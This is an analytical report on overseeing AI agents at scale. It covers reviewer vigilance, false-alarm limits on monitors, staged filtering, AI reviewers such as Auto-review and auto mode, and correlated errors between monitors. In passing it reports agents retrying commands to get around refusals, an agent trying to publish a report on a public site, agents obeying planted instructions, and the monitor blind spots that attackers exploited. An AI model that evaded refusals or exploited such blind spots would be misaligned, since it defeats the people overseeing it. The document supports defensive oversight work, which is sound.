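A well-chosen cue can make review faster. One scientist in the laboratory checked an analysis of walking flies by plotting the positions of the left and right front legs. A fly's legs alternate, so the two lines should rise and fall in opposite phase. If they do not, there is an error earlier in the analysis. But the plot can look fine even when the agent has shifted every label by one video frame, an easy mistake when moving data between a programming language that counts from zero and one that counts from one. The scientist knew to look for this shift only because he understood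 the method.

### Confident reviewers who missed the defect

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when people do take the time to check. They gave each of 36 participants six short Python tasks and an AI coding agent to write the code. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a silent defect, meaning it broke a requirement but passed the supplied checks. The instructions explained that those checks covered only basic functions.

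Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five. Most had made some effort to check:

| How far the participant got | Tasks out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did any check beyond the compulsory one | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
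| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes, bringing the total to 28. The largest drop was between the cases where participants checked something and those where they checked something relevant to the defect. In a billing task, for example, the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. In five cases, participants saw a result that revealed the defect but did not understand what it meant.

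The participants were paying attention, but many lacked a good idea of what might be wrong, which is a different failure from clicking through a prompt. Beginners fixed 16.7% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57.1%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, but some of the extra time presumably went on fixing it.

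An obvious failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. When a silent defect came directly after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, participants fixed 12 of 24. When one correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. Only six people contributed to the second figure, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. The tasks also varied in difficulty, with success rates from 8% to 75%, so the overall figure of 39% is a poor guide to defects in general. If the pattern holds, good agents will be harder to oversee, because they may complete hundreds of tasks between visible failures.

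### Breaks, fewer prompts and better interfaces

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that better oversight tools are necessary but won't be enough on their own, partly because people lose the skills that oversight requires when they stop doing the work themselves. They collect many proposals for redesigning oversight, including enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, reviewing related actions as a batch, and planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them.

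Vigilance research provides good evidence that breaks help people stay alert, and an organisation can introduce them right away. But the benefit may be small. Even if breaks had kept every tester in Anthropic's experiment as alert as at the start, the testers would have refused only about 17% of the dangerous commands.

Reducing the number of prompts looks more promising, because it gives reviewers more time to think about each one and can raise the share that are dangerous. But false alarms make it hard to decide which cases should reach a person. Even very good screening would leave dangerous cases rare. If it raised their share from one in a million to one in a hundred, they would be only as common as the targets were when Wolfe's searchers missed 30% of them.

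Interfaces can help people ask better questions. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest showing reviewers which requirements the passing checks did not test. This would address the most common failure in their experiment, but they have not tried it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest asking reviewers to record their own view before they see what the agent recommends, so that the recommendation doesn't influence them. This takes time, and people may dislike it. More explanation from the agent could backfire, because reviewers may go along with a fluent account of why an action is safe, as they might with any other advice.

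Slowing down somewhat may be worthwhile. In *To Tab or Not to Tab*, Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) added attention checks to a tool that suggests code to students. Students who accepted suggestions more often did worse on the checks, and those who spent longer on suggestions did better. These are only correlations, so forcing people to wait may not produce the same benefit. Becker and colleagues note that in visual search, making people wait before they answered did not remove the prevalence effect.

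### Planted test cases

Airports already plant false threats, using software that projects the image of a gun or an explosive into the X-ray of a real bag and then tells the screener it was a test. The evidence that this also improves detection of real targets is mixed. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for the prevalence effect, and only inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked. That remedy also increased false alarms.

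Becker and colleagues improved detection by scattering planted targets through the task. In one experiment, people searched for a T or an O among similar letters, and detection of the real targets rose from 68.0% to 75.6% with no significant change in false alarms. But in another version, where all the planted targets were the same letter, people got no better at finding the other one. A reviewer who practises on planted commands that delete databases may therefore get no better at noticing an agent that copies a password.

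*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) tested whether one reader with many planted tumour cases could do better than two readers without them. The study used simulated images and volunteers who were not radiologists. When the tumours were more realistic, planting raised both correct detections and false alarms, and readers were about as good at telling images with tumours from those without as they were without planting. Chen and Howe decided not to recommend a clinical trial.

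Planted cases also use up review time. A quarter of the images in Becker and colleagues' experiment were planted. At that rate, staff who can do 1,000 reviews a day would have 750 left for real actions. They would catch more real harm only if planting raised their recall by more than a third, and the rise from 68.0% to 75.6% is much smaller. Reviewers who start at 13.6% recall would need to reach only about 18%, which seems achievable, though nobody has shown it for agent commands.

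Planting far fewer cases would still measure how well reviewers are doing, which can't be judged from approval rates or reviewers' confidence. Planting 20 cases a day among the 1,000 reviews would give 400 in 20 working days, enough to estimate the share of dangerous requests the team catches to within about five percentage points. The estimate would apply only to the kinds of danger that someone thought to plant.

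## False alarms and the limit on human reviews

Reviewers can only judge the actions that reach them, so even perfect reviewers would miss harm that nobody sent their way. In the running example, staff examine 1,000 actions a day, and a monitor has to pick them out of 10 million. A monitor typically gives each action a score for how suspicious it looks and flags every action above a threshold. Because harmful actions are so rare, harmless ones take up nearly all the reviews, which limits how often the monitor can afford a false alarm:

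highest affordable false-alarm rate ≈ reviews ÷ actions

With 1,000 reviews a day, the monitor can flag one harmless action in 100 if agents take 100,000 actions daily, but only one in 10,000 if they take 10 million. For comparison, Auto-review's denial rate in OpenAI's snapshot was 7 in 10,000.

### The threshold rises with volume

Suppose the scores of harmless actions follow a bell curve centred on 0 and those of harmful actions follow one centred on 3, both with a standard deviation of 1. The curves overlap, so no threshold separates them perfectly. Suppose also that nearly all actions are harmless and reviewers can handle about 1,000 false alarms a day. At 100,000 actions a day, the threshold has to be 2.33, which flags 1% of harmless actions and about 75% of harmful ones (the recall). At 10 million actions a day, the threshold has to be 3.72, which is above the average harmful score,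 and recall drops to 24%.

The calculation is:

recall = Φ(separation − threshold)

The separation is the distance between the two centres, here 3, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

| Actions a day | Highest affordable false-alarm rate | Threshold | Recall | Separation needed for 75% recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 in 100 | 2.33 | 75% | 3.0 |
| 1 million | 1 in 1,000 | 3.09 | 46% | 3.8 |
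| 10 million | 1 in 10,000 | 3.72 | 24% | 4.4 |
| 100 million | 1 in 100,000 | 4.26 | 10% | 4.9 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 1 million | 4.75 | 4% | 5.4 |

The monitor is the same in every row. If one action in a million is harmful, going from 100,000 to 10 million actions a day raises the number of harmful actions missed from 0.025 to 7.6 a day, about 300 times as many misses for 100 times as many actions. The number caught also rises, from 0.075 to 2.4 a day, so an organisation that counted only the harmful actions it caught might think its oversight was improving.

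Real scores probably do not follow bell curves. If odd-looking harmless actions are more common than the curve implies, the threshold has to rise further and recall falls faster. But some harmful actions are blatant, and if a group of these had scores centred on 6, the monitor would still catch about 89% of them at a billion actions a day.

### How much better the monitor would have to be

The last column of the table is more encouraging, because the required separation grows slowly with volume. To keep recall at 75% while volume grows a hundredfold, the separation has to rise from 3 to about 4.4. Another hundredfold increase takes it only to about 5.4. A bell curve thins out very quickly, so a small increase in the threshold removes a large share of the false alarms.

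Combining several monitors can increase the separation. If two monitors each have a separation of 3 and make independent errors, adding their scores gives a separation of 3 × √2, or about 4.2. That would bring recall at 10 million actions back up to 70%. Four such monitors would reach 6, which is more than enough for a billion actions. But monitors that read the same record may be misled by the same things, so their errors may not be independent. Giving a monitor more information, such as the user's original request, can also improve it.

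*Ruling the Unruly* (2025) examined the rules that security teams use to detect network attacks. Rules caused much more work if they relied on indirect signs of an attack, did not limit repeated alerts, or did not distinguish successful attacks from failed ones. Applying better design principles to the rules at one security centre reduced the workload while maintaining coverage.

Limiting repeated alerts could be especially useful for agents, because ten thousand copies of one model may all trigger the same false alarm. One person could settle all of those alerts with a single decision. The number of reviews would then depend on the number of different kinds of alarm, which may grow much more slowly than the number of actions. The risk is that a wrong decision would apply to every alert in the group.

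### Why most alarms are false

A monitor can have a very low false-alarm rate and still be wrong almost every time it raises an alarm. The share of alarms that are true depends on how common harm is:

true share of alarms = (harmful share × recall) ÷ (harmful share × recall + harmless share × false-alarm rate)

At 10 million actions a day, about 2.4 of the 1,000 actions the example monitor sends to people are harmful, so roughly one alarm in 420 is true. A reviewer who examines 50 flagged actions a day would see a harmful one every eight or nine working days, compared with once in about 80 years if the actions were picked at random. Harmful actions would still make up only 0.24% of what the reviewer sees, which is rare enough for the prevalence effect to matter.

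Overlooking this effect is a common error called the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) illustrates it with a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the healthy people who test positive far outnumber the sick people who do.

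Axelsson then applied the same reasoning to a small computer network with a few dozen users. Each day it produced a million log records and had two attempted break-ins that each affected about ten records. Even if a detector caught every break-in, it would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be true. If it caught only 70% at the same false-alarm rate, about 58% of its alarms would still be true, so false alarms matter far more here than missed attacks. At 100 false alarms a day, only about 2% of alarms would be true, and Axelsson expected that nobody would care about them.

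Axelsson assumed the number of break-ins and had no experiments on how many false alarms security staff would tolerate. Axelsson compared this requirement with published tests and found that several detectors had false-alarm rates 10 to 1,000 times too high, though a few came close to meeting it.

Later measurements show that true alarms can be even rarer. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues studied the alerts at a working security operations centre, where analysts watch an organisation's systems for attacks. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026) report in *The Exclusion Ratchet* that the centre received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, and that 0.01% of them were true attacks. That is about 2 to 13 true alerts a day.

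Another 49% of the alerts were correct about what had happened, but the activity had a legitimate business reason. Security staff questioned by Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic for *99% False Positives* also attributed most false alarms to real matches with an innocent explanation. A monitor for agents is likely to have this problem too, because it may correctly detect that an agent deleted a database but have no record that the user asked for the deletion.

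### What security teams do with too many alerts

False alarms seem to be getting worse for security teams. In the *SANS 2025 Detection and Response Survey* (Lemon, 2025), 73% of respondents named false positives as a main challenge in detecting threats, up from 64% a year earlier. The share who encountered them more than 80% of the time rose from 13% to 20%.

TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) reports that the average organisation in a 2026 Ponemon Institute study received 4,330 alerts a day, had seven people to manage them, and investigated 37%. Each person therefore investigated about 229 alerts a day, which allows roughly two minutes per alert in an eight-hour day. SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026) calculates that spending ten minutes on each of 4,500 alerts would take nearly 94 analysts working without breaks.

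It is less clear how much harm comes from ignoring alerts. Expert Insights' *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* (2026) describes a survey of 250 security professionals in which 60% said an alert nobody investigated had later become a serious incident. But Intezer's *Alert fatigue is costing you* reports that only about 1% of confirmed incidents began as alerts rated low-severity or informational. If that is typical, teams that rank alerts and ignore the lowest-ranked ones would miss few real threats, although a large organisation could still miss about one a week. Companies that sell security products paid for or published most of these figures, and they benefit if the problem looks severe.

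Teams also reduce noise by adding exclusions, which stop a rule from raising an alert in a particular situation. For example, a rule might ignore a backup program that legitimately reads a whole disk. An exclusion lowers recall to zero for that one situation, while raising a threshold lowers it a little for many kinds of harm.

Dhananjeyan and Kumaran studied nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules. Contributors added exclusions 1,642 times and removed them only 304 times. The researchers estimate that 86.7% of exclusions were still in force three years later. Exclusions lasted just as long when the rule was the only one in the collection that covered a particular kind of attack, which suggests that nobody was prioritising the riskiest ones for review. Teams may manage their private rules more carefully than volunteers manage a public collection. But adding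 an exclusion solves an immediate problem, while removing one requires finding out why it was added. An organisation that excludes actions from its agent monitor could give each exclusion an expiry date, so that someone has to look at it again.

### Filtering in stages

Starting with the check that uses the least computing power saves computing power as well as reviewers' time. In the running example, the first check could reduce 10 million actions to 100,000, and the second could reduce those to the 1,000 that people examine. If the second check uses 100 times as much computing power per action as the first, running it on 1% of actions only doubles the total. Running it on all 10 million would use 50 times as much as the two stages together.

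The drawback is that each stage loses some of the harmful actions. Suppose 10 of the 10 million are harmful:

| Stage | Actions examined | Harmful actions among them | Recall at this stage | Harmful actions caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap check | 10 million | 10 | 90% | 9 |
| Costlier check | 100,000 | 9 | 80% | 7.2 |
| People | 1,000 | 7.2 | 70% | 5 |

The overall recall is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50%, even though each stage catches most of the harmful actions that reach it. If the people caught only 17% instead of 70%, as Anthropic's testers did early in their sessions, overall recall would be about 12%. Each stage's recall has to be measured on the cases that reach it, which may be harder than average because an earlier stage has already removed some of the easily recognised harmless actions.

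A later check cannot recover anything that an earlier one discarded, so it makes sense to design the first check for high recall, even if it raises many false alarms, and to use the later checks for strict sorting.

In the bell-curve model, a single monitor with a separation of 3 has 24% recall when it may flag only one harmless action in 10,000. Two such monitors in sequence, each flagging one harmless action in 100, have 56% recall (75% × 75%) if their errors are independent. Adding their scores instead would give 70%, because in a sequence the second monitor never examines an action that scores just below the first threshold. However, the sequence requires the second monitor to examine only about 1% of the actions. If the second monitor repeats the first one's judgment, recall stays at 24%.

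*SIR-Bench* (2026) reports test results for one possible second stage, an AI agent that investigates security alerts. The test had 794 cases, of which 475 were real incidents. The agent kept 97.1% of the real incidents and rejected 73.4% of the false alarms. The recall is very good, but at that rejection rate about 27,000 of the 100,000 flagged actions in the running example would still reach the staff, who can handle 1,000. The second stage in that example has to reject 99% of the harmless cases it receives. The agent kept more real incidents in the categories where it rejected fewer false alarms. For brute-force password guessing, it kept 99.3% of the real incidents and rejected 61.0% of the false alarms, while for misconfigured systems it kept 94.0% and rejected 82.7%.

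The monitoring system that OpenAI announced in August 2026 is a staged filter of this kind, running from classifiers through automated investigators to people. OpenAI estimates that it adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it monitors, though the figure varies a lot between workloads. For 10,000 similar agents, that would be about as much computing power as another 2,000 agents use. This is substantial, but far more realistic than hiring the 23,000 or more people that full human coverage would take.

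OpenAI's earlier monitoring focused on internal use of its most advanced models and on its largest training runs, and did not cover every run that used tools. OpenAI now requires the new system for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as one it calls Sol. For Astra, a more capable model, the requirement extends to all use with tools. Wider coverage lets the monitor catch harm in places it did not cover before. But it also gives the same reviewers more actions to check, so the false-alarm rate has to fall unless OpenAI adds staff.

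False alarms at the last stage can also interrupt research if staff cannot quickly rule them out. OpenAI's announcement includes no recall or false-alarm rate, so the 20% figure measures cost, not how much harm the system catches.

### When sending more cases to people makes things worse

The threshold calculation assumes that the thousandth review of the day is as good as the first. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer who gets tired. The reviewer judges every case correctly up to a capacity C, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further case, down to a minimum of 20%:

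reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, cases so far − C))

Turan applied this to 125 actions of the kind a coding agent might take, which an AI model had scored for risk. A dangerous action gets through if its score is too low for it to reach the reviewer, or if the reviewer is too tired to notice the danger. Sending more actions to the reviewer reduces the first kind of failure and increases the second, so the safest rate is somewhere in the middle:

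| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to send | Danger that gets through at that share | Danger that gets through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cases | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 cases | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 cases | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The model also gives a rough rule for when another review is worthwhile. Suppose a reviewer is past capacity but not yet at the minimum, and ten harmful cases are still to come. Reviewing one more case before them lowers the chance of catching each by two percentage points, so the reviewer catches 0.2 fewer of them on average. Adding the case is worthwhile only if it has more than a 20% chance of being harmful, and somewhat more than that if the reviewer might miss it.

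Turan acknowledges that the middle optimum follows directly from the assumption that reviewers tire in this way. No people took part in the study. The percentages should not be used as targets, because Turan deliberately chose many difficult actions and labelled 83 of the 125 as needing approval or blocking, whereas only one action in a million is harmful in the running example. At that rate, sending even 1% of actions to people would hide the few harmful ones among thousands of harmless ones. The labels are also uncertain, since three AI-simulated reviewers with different attitudes to risk agreed only moderately about which actions were dangerous.

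### Comparing agents by how much review they need

An organisation can also start with the reliability it needs and work out how much human review that takes. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, did this for 16 AI systems and 750 questions about medical records, such as whether a patient developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each system gave an answer and stated how confident it was. Answers above a confidence threshold went through automatically, and the rest counted as going to a person:

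reliability = share accepted × accuracy of accepted answers + share reviewed × accuracy of review

The researchers chose each threshold using half of the cases and tested it on the other half. A system passed only if they could conclude with 95% confidence that its reliability, including the human reviews, was at least 76%.

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%. But GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases to pass, while Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%. Sonnet 5 needed fewer reviews because its confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. Given one right and one wrong answer, Sonnet 5 was more confident in the right one about 68% of the time, and GPT-5.4 about 60% (counting ties as half). The reported results imply that the answers given without review were about 84% correct for Sonnet 5 and about 78% for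 GPT-5.4. A team that can do 1,000 reviews a day could therefore support about 3,400 audits a day with Sonnet 5 and about 2,600 with GPT-5.4.

Comparisons at a single target can mislead because some systems use only a few confidence values, so their thresholds can only move in large steps. Qwen-3.7-Plus needed review of 61.9% of cases and MiniMax-M3 needed review of 33.9%, even though Qwen-3.7-Plus ranked its answers better and was equally accurate on its own. The nearest usable threshold for Qwen-3.7-Plus gave a reliability of about 87%, well above the target. Gemini-3.1-Pro used only five confidence values and could meet the target only by sending every case to a person.

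Chatrath and colleagues did not have people review the cases in this study. They assumed that reviewers would be right 90% of the time, and calculated how far that accuracy could fall before each system failed. Sonnet 5 would still pass with reviewers who were right 68% of the time, while GPT-5.4 would need about 81%. A system that sends more of its work to people depends more on their accuracy.

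## Using AI systems to review AI agents

People can review about 1,000 of the 10 million daily actions in the running example, so an AI system has to judge most of the rest. An AI reviewer can keep up with the agents' output, and the classifier in Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers did no worse in long sessions. But AI reviewers also make mistakes, and two reviewers may make the same ones.

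### What the reviewer sees

When a Codex agent asks to act outside its sandbox, for example to fetch a file from the internet, a separate agent called Auto-review approves or denies the request based on what the user asked for, the environment, the security policy and the likely impact. It is meant to deny actions that could leak secrets, delete data, weaken security or run untrusted code, though it may approve a risky action that the user explicitly requested. Trębacz and colleagues use a separate agent because the main agent's job is to finish the task, which creates pressure to treat the sandbox boundary as another obstacle.

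Experimental evidence also supports using a separate reviewer. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate actions either in a fresh conversation or in one where the model appeared to have just taken the action itself. The models tended to rate the same action as safer when it appeared to be their own. In one setting, this made them five times as likely to approve code that obeyed malicious instructions planted in the files. Simply telling a model that it had written the code did not have this effect.

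The bias was strongest when models rated actions they had just produced themselves. An organisation that tests a self-checking agent on a fixed set of examples may therefore overestimate how well it will work.

Anthropic's auto mode also uses a separate reviewer, a classifier that reads the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent cannot talk the classifier into a bad decision, and the results because they may contain hostile instructions. When Anthropic included both, the classifier did worse on a test of actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. When Anthropic removed the user's messages too, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

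Withholding information from the classifier makes some actions harder to judge. If an agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked up the name or invented it.

Delegation creates a similar problem. When one agent gives work to another, the instructions look like a user's message in the second agent's record, so everything the second agent does may seem authorised. Anthropic therefore runs the classifier when the work is delegated, while the real user's words are still available, and again on all the second agent's actions when it returns its results. The check at delegation is especially important for an organisation with 10,000 instances, because many of its agents may take instructions only from other agents.

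### What happens after a refusal

When Auto-review refuses an action, it gives a reason, and the agent usually finds a safer way to continue. In OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 actions, only 3 of the 7 refusals ended with a question to the user. Auto mode works similarly. For example, when an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. The classifier blocked this, and the system asked the user what to do next.

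Letting the agent continue makes false alarms much less disruptive, but it also gives the agent another chance to do something harmful. Suppose a reviewer wrongly approves 10% of dangerous requests and its errors are independent from one attempt to the next. An agent then has a 27% chance of getting at least one approval in three tries (1 − 0.9³) and a 65% chance in ten. Both companies limit repeated attempts. Auto-review stops the trajectory after repeated refusals. Auto mode returns to manual approval after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session, or ends the process if there is no user to ask.

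The safety of a refusal also depends on how the agent responds. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test that started each task just after Auto-review had refused an action. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs at its highest reasoning effort, nearly always by retrying a similar command. The newer Astra never tried to get around it. OpenAI built the test after training Astra, so the test could not have been part of its training, but the company warns that this result does not mean the model will respect every restriction.

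### How many dangerous actions the reviewers catch

OpenAI measured Auto-review's recall on several kinds of test, including artificial cases, because its ordinary traffic contains too few dangerous actions:

| Type of test | Share refused |
|---|---|
| The agent oversteps its task, for example by weakening security | 90.3% |
| Planted instructions to run outside code, expose secrets or upload data | 99.3% |
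| Planted instructions of all kinds, including deletion and tampering | 90.2% |
| Hard cases from MonitoringBench | 96.1% |

Trębacz and colleagues explain that the reviewer considered most of the misses behind the 90.2% too minor to block, and that researchers often agreed with that judgment. The MonitoringBench figure is easier to achieve than it looks, because a trajectory counts as caught if the reviewer would refuse even one action in it.

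In real work, Auto-review approved 99.1% of the requests it examined. Its decisions were compared with users' approvals, so its refusals look like false alarms. But people approve many dangerous commands, so some of those refusals may have been correct.

Because Auto-review does not check actions inside the sandbox, its overall recall is:

overall recall = share of harmful actions that reach the reviewer × recall on those actions

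If 80% of harmful actions crossed the sandbox boundary, a reviewer with 90.3% recall would catch about 72% of the total. If only half crossed it, the reviewer would catch about 45%.

Trębacz and colleagues also say that Auto-review does not protect against a scheming model, meaning one that strategically hides its intent. They recommend adding other kinds of monitoring, including monitors that read the agent's reasoning.

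Anthropic's figures for an early version of auto mode show that reducing false alarms let more dangerous actions through. A quick first check wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, and a more careful second check reduced this to 0.4%. But on a set of 52 real cases where Claude had overstepped, the share of dangerous actions missed rose from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. It could be even higher, because the set includes only cases that somebody noticed. Even a 0.4% false-alarm rate would mean about 40,000 wrong refusals among 10 million actions, which is tolerable only because agents usually recover without a person's help.

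### Comparing real sessions

Anthropic also looked for evidence that auto mode reduces harm in ordinary use. It took Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged, all from accounts that had opted in to this use of their data. An AI model graded each session on the severity of any harm, from 0 to 10, and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A score of 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a production database. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm of at least this severity that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. The rate was also lower in auto mode at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

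This is encouraging, but sessions were not randomly assigned to a mode. People who keep manual approval may do so because they work on riskier systems. The comparison could also be biased in the other direction, because auto mode allows longer runs, which give an agent more opportunities to do harm.

The percentages also depend on how many sessions the pipeline flagged. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, 63 of which contained serious unrequested harm. If the pipeline flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones in each mode, the results would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the two modes were equally safe. Anthropic does not report how many sessions the pipeline flagged in each mode.

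Another possible problem is that the grader was itself an AI model. If it tends to miss the same kinds of harm as the auto mode classifier, it will count harmful actions that the classifier allowed as harmless. This would make auto mode look safer than it is, and would favor manual approval much less. A better test would assign modes at random and have people grade a random sample of sessions without knowing which mode was used. The sample would need to be very large because serious harm is rare.

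Anthropic got more direct evidence about the classifier from outside testing. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic used the attacks that got past the classifier to improve it, mainly by giving it more information about the environment, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo then tested it again, including on attacks Anthropic had never seen. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

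On the unseen attacks, the improved classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. This is good evidence that Anthropic did more than patch the examples it received. The 7% miss rate applies only to these attacks, which Apollo designed to find weaknesses. The rate in ordinary work could be quite different.

### Automated code review

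AI systems also review finished code before anyone merges it. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI reviewer that checks every pull request inside OpenAI. The reviewer can search the whole repository and run code. In OpenAI's tests, a model with this access caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms than one given only the changed lines.

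OpenAI wants the reviewer to comment only when the expected benefit is positive:

value of a comment = chance it is right × cost saved − cost of checking − chance it is wrong × cost of a false alarm

If a correct comment saves an hour, checking a comment takes ten minutes, and a false alarm wastes another five, a comment is worth making when it has more than about a 23% chance of being right. If catching a bug would save 40 hours, the required chance falls below 1%, so a good reviewer should report possible severe bugs even on weak evidence. OpenAI nevertheless accepted missing somewhat more bugs to avoid false alarms, because developers stop using a reviewer that produces too many.

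Authors changed their code in response to 46% of the Codex reviewer's comments on pull requests written entirely by Codex, and 53% of its comments on human-written ones. These figures measure whether comments are useful, but we can learn little from them about the bugs the reviewer missed. In a separate test on known bugs, the reviewer found a larger share of the bugs in human-written code than in Codex-written code. Codex's code writer and reviewer use the same underlying model, so they may miss the same bugs, although the bugs in Codex's code may also have been harder to find. The test could not include bugs that nobody had discovered.

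In a talk with the same title, Trębacz (2025) said that people at OpenAI had already begun to rely on a clean review as proof that code was safe. Trębacz also described dismissing a comment as wrong, then finding after an hour of investigating that the reviewer was right. If checking one comment can take an expert an hour, many developers will probably trust or ignore the reviewer without checking.

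Outside OpenAI, AI reviewers seem to have made decisions faster without making reviews better. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.02 million reviewed pull requests from 207 open-source projects. It compared each project before it used AI reviewers, after it introduced language models that comment on code, and after it introduced agents. In projects that adopted AI gradually, the average time to a decision fell from 8.5 to 6.0 days per thousand changed lines. In those that adopted agents rapidly, it fell from 10.4 to 5.9 days. A smaller group of projects that had adopted language models early and heavily saw no significant change.

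Some of the improvement may come from how Zhong and colleagues measured speed. They divided review time by the number of lines, so reviewing a large change looks faster than reviewing a small one even if both take the same time, and agents tended to take part in reviews of larger changes.

The researchers measured quality through six warning signs, such as a missing description or a change of more than 500 lines. At least one sign appeared in 69–76% of human-only reviews and 78–94% of reviews involving AI. Most of this difference came from one sign, which is that the same reviewer handles at least half of an author's changes. A project that runs one AI reviewer on everything will show this sign however good the reviewer is. The study did not count bugs, so it is weak evidence that AI makes reviews worse, but it also provides no evidence that AI improves them.

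People did less of the inspection. In most reviews that an agent started or that involved several agents, an agent summarised the change and a person replied with one short comment. One person wrote, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me", and the project merged the change.

### When two monitors miss the same actions

An organisation can add a second monitor to catch harmful actions that its first one misses, but the second helps less if both tend to miss the same actions. If monitors A and B each miss 10% of harmful actions and their errors are independent, together they miss 1%. If B misses half of the actions that A misses, together they miss 5%.

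Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that covers the cases in between:

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between the errors. The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second term comes from shared weaknesses. When both monitors miss 10%, the formula reduces to 1% + 9% × ρ.

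Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models from five families on true and false claims, using simple classifiers called probes to read each model's judgment from its internal activity. With one kind of probe, the errors had an average correlation of 0.36 for two models in the same family and 0.26 for models in different families. If agent monitors with 10% miss rates had similar correlations, the running example, with 10 harmful actions a day, would look like this:

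| How the errors are related | Correlation | Both miss | Average time between misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 1% | 10 days |
| Different model families | 0.26 | 3.3% | 3 days |
| Same model family | 0.36 | 4.2% | 2.4 days |
| B misses half of what A misses | 0.44 | 5% | 2 days |
| Identical | 1 | 10% | 1 day |

Using a model from a different family helps in this table, but the benefit can disappear if that model is less accurate. In the experiment, both models in a pair accepted 8.9% of false claims when they came from different families, compared with 9.8% when they came from the same family. With another kind of probe, the rate was slightly worse across families, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so testing the actual pair is better than assuming that two developers' models will fail differently. Two monitors from the same family that each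 miss 5% would jointly miss about 2%, which is better than the result from two monitors from different families that each miss 10%.

Measuring shared errors usually requires knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues found a partial way around this by asking models about opposite claims, such as whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. If two models both label both claims true, they must share an error, and nobody needs to know which claim is false. But this method detects only contradictions, so it can't distinguish two models that consistently answer that 61 is larger from two that are both right.

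### Why nine reviewers can be worth about two

Larger panels of models have the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. Kohli used a standard statistical formula to estimate how many independent reviewers the panel was worth:

effective votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × average correlation)

The panel's nine models had an average correlation of 0.39, which made them equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Even an unlimited number of models with that correlation would be equivalent to only about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%. When all nine models agreed, they were right about 91% of the time.

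The problem may be somewhat smaller than these results suggest. Kohli deliberately included many questions on which 100 human annotators disagreed, and counted the majority's answer as correct. Some of the shared errors may therefore have been reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences.

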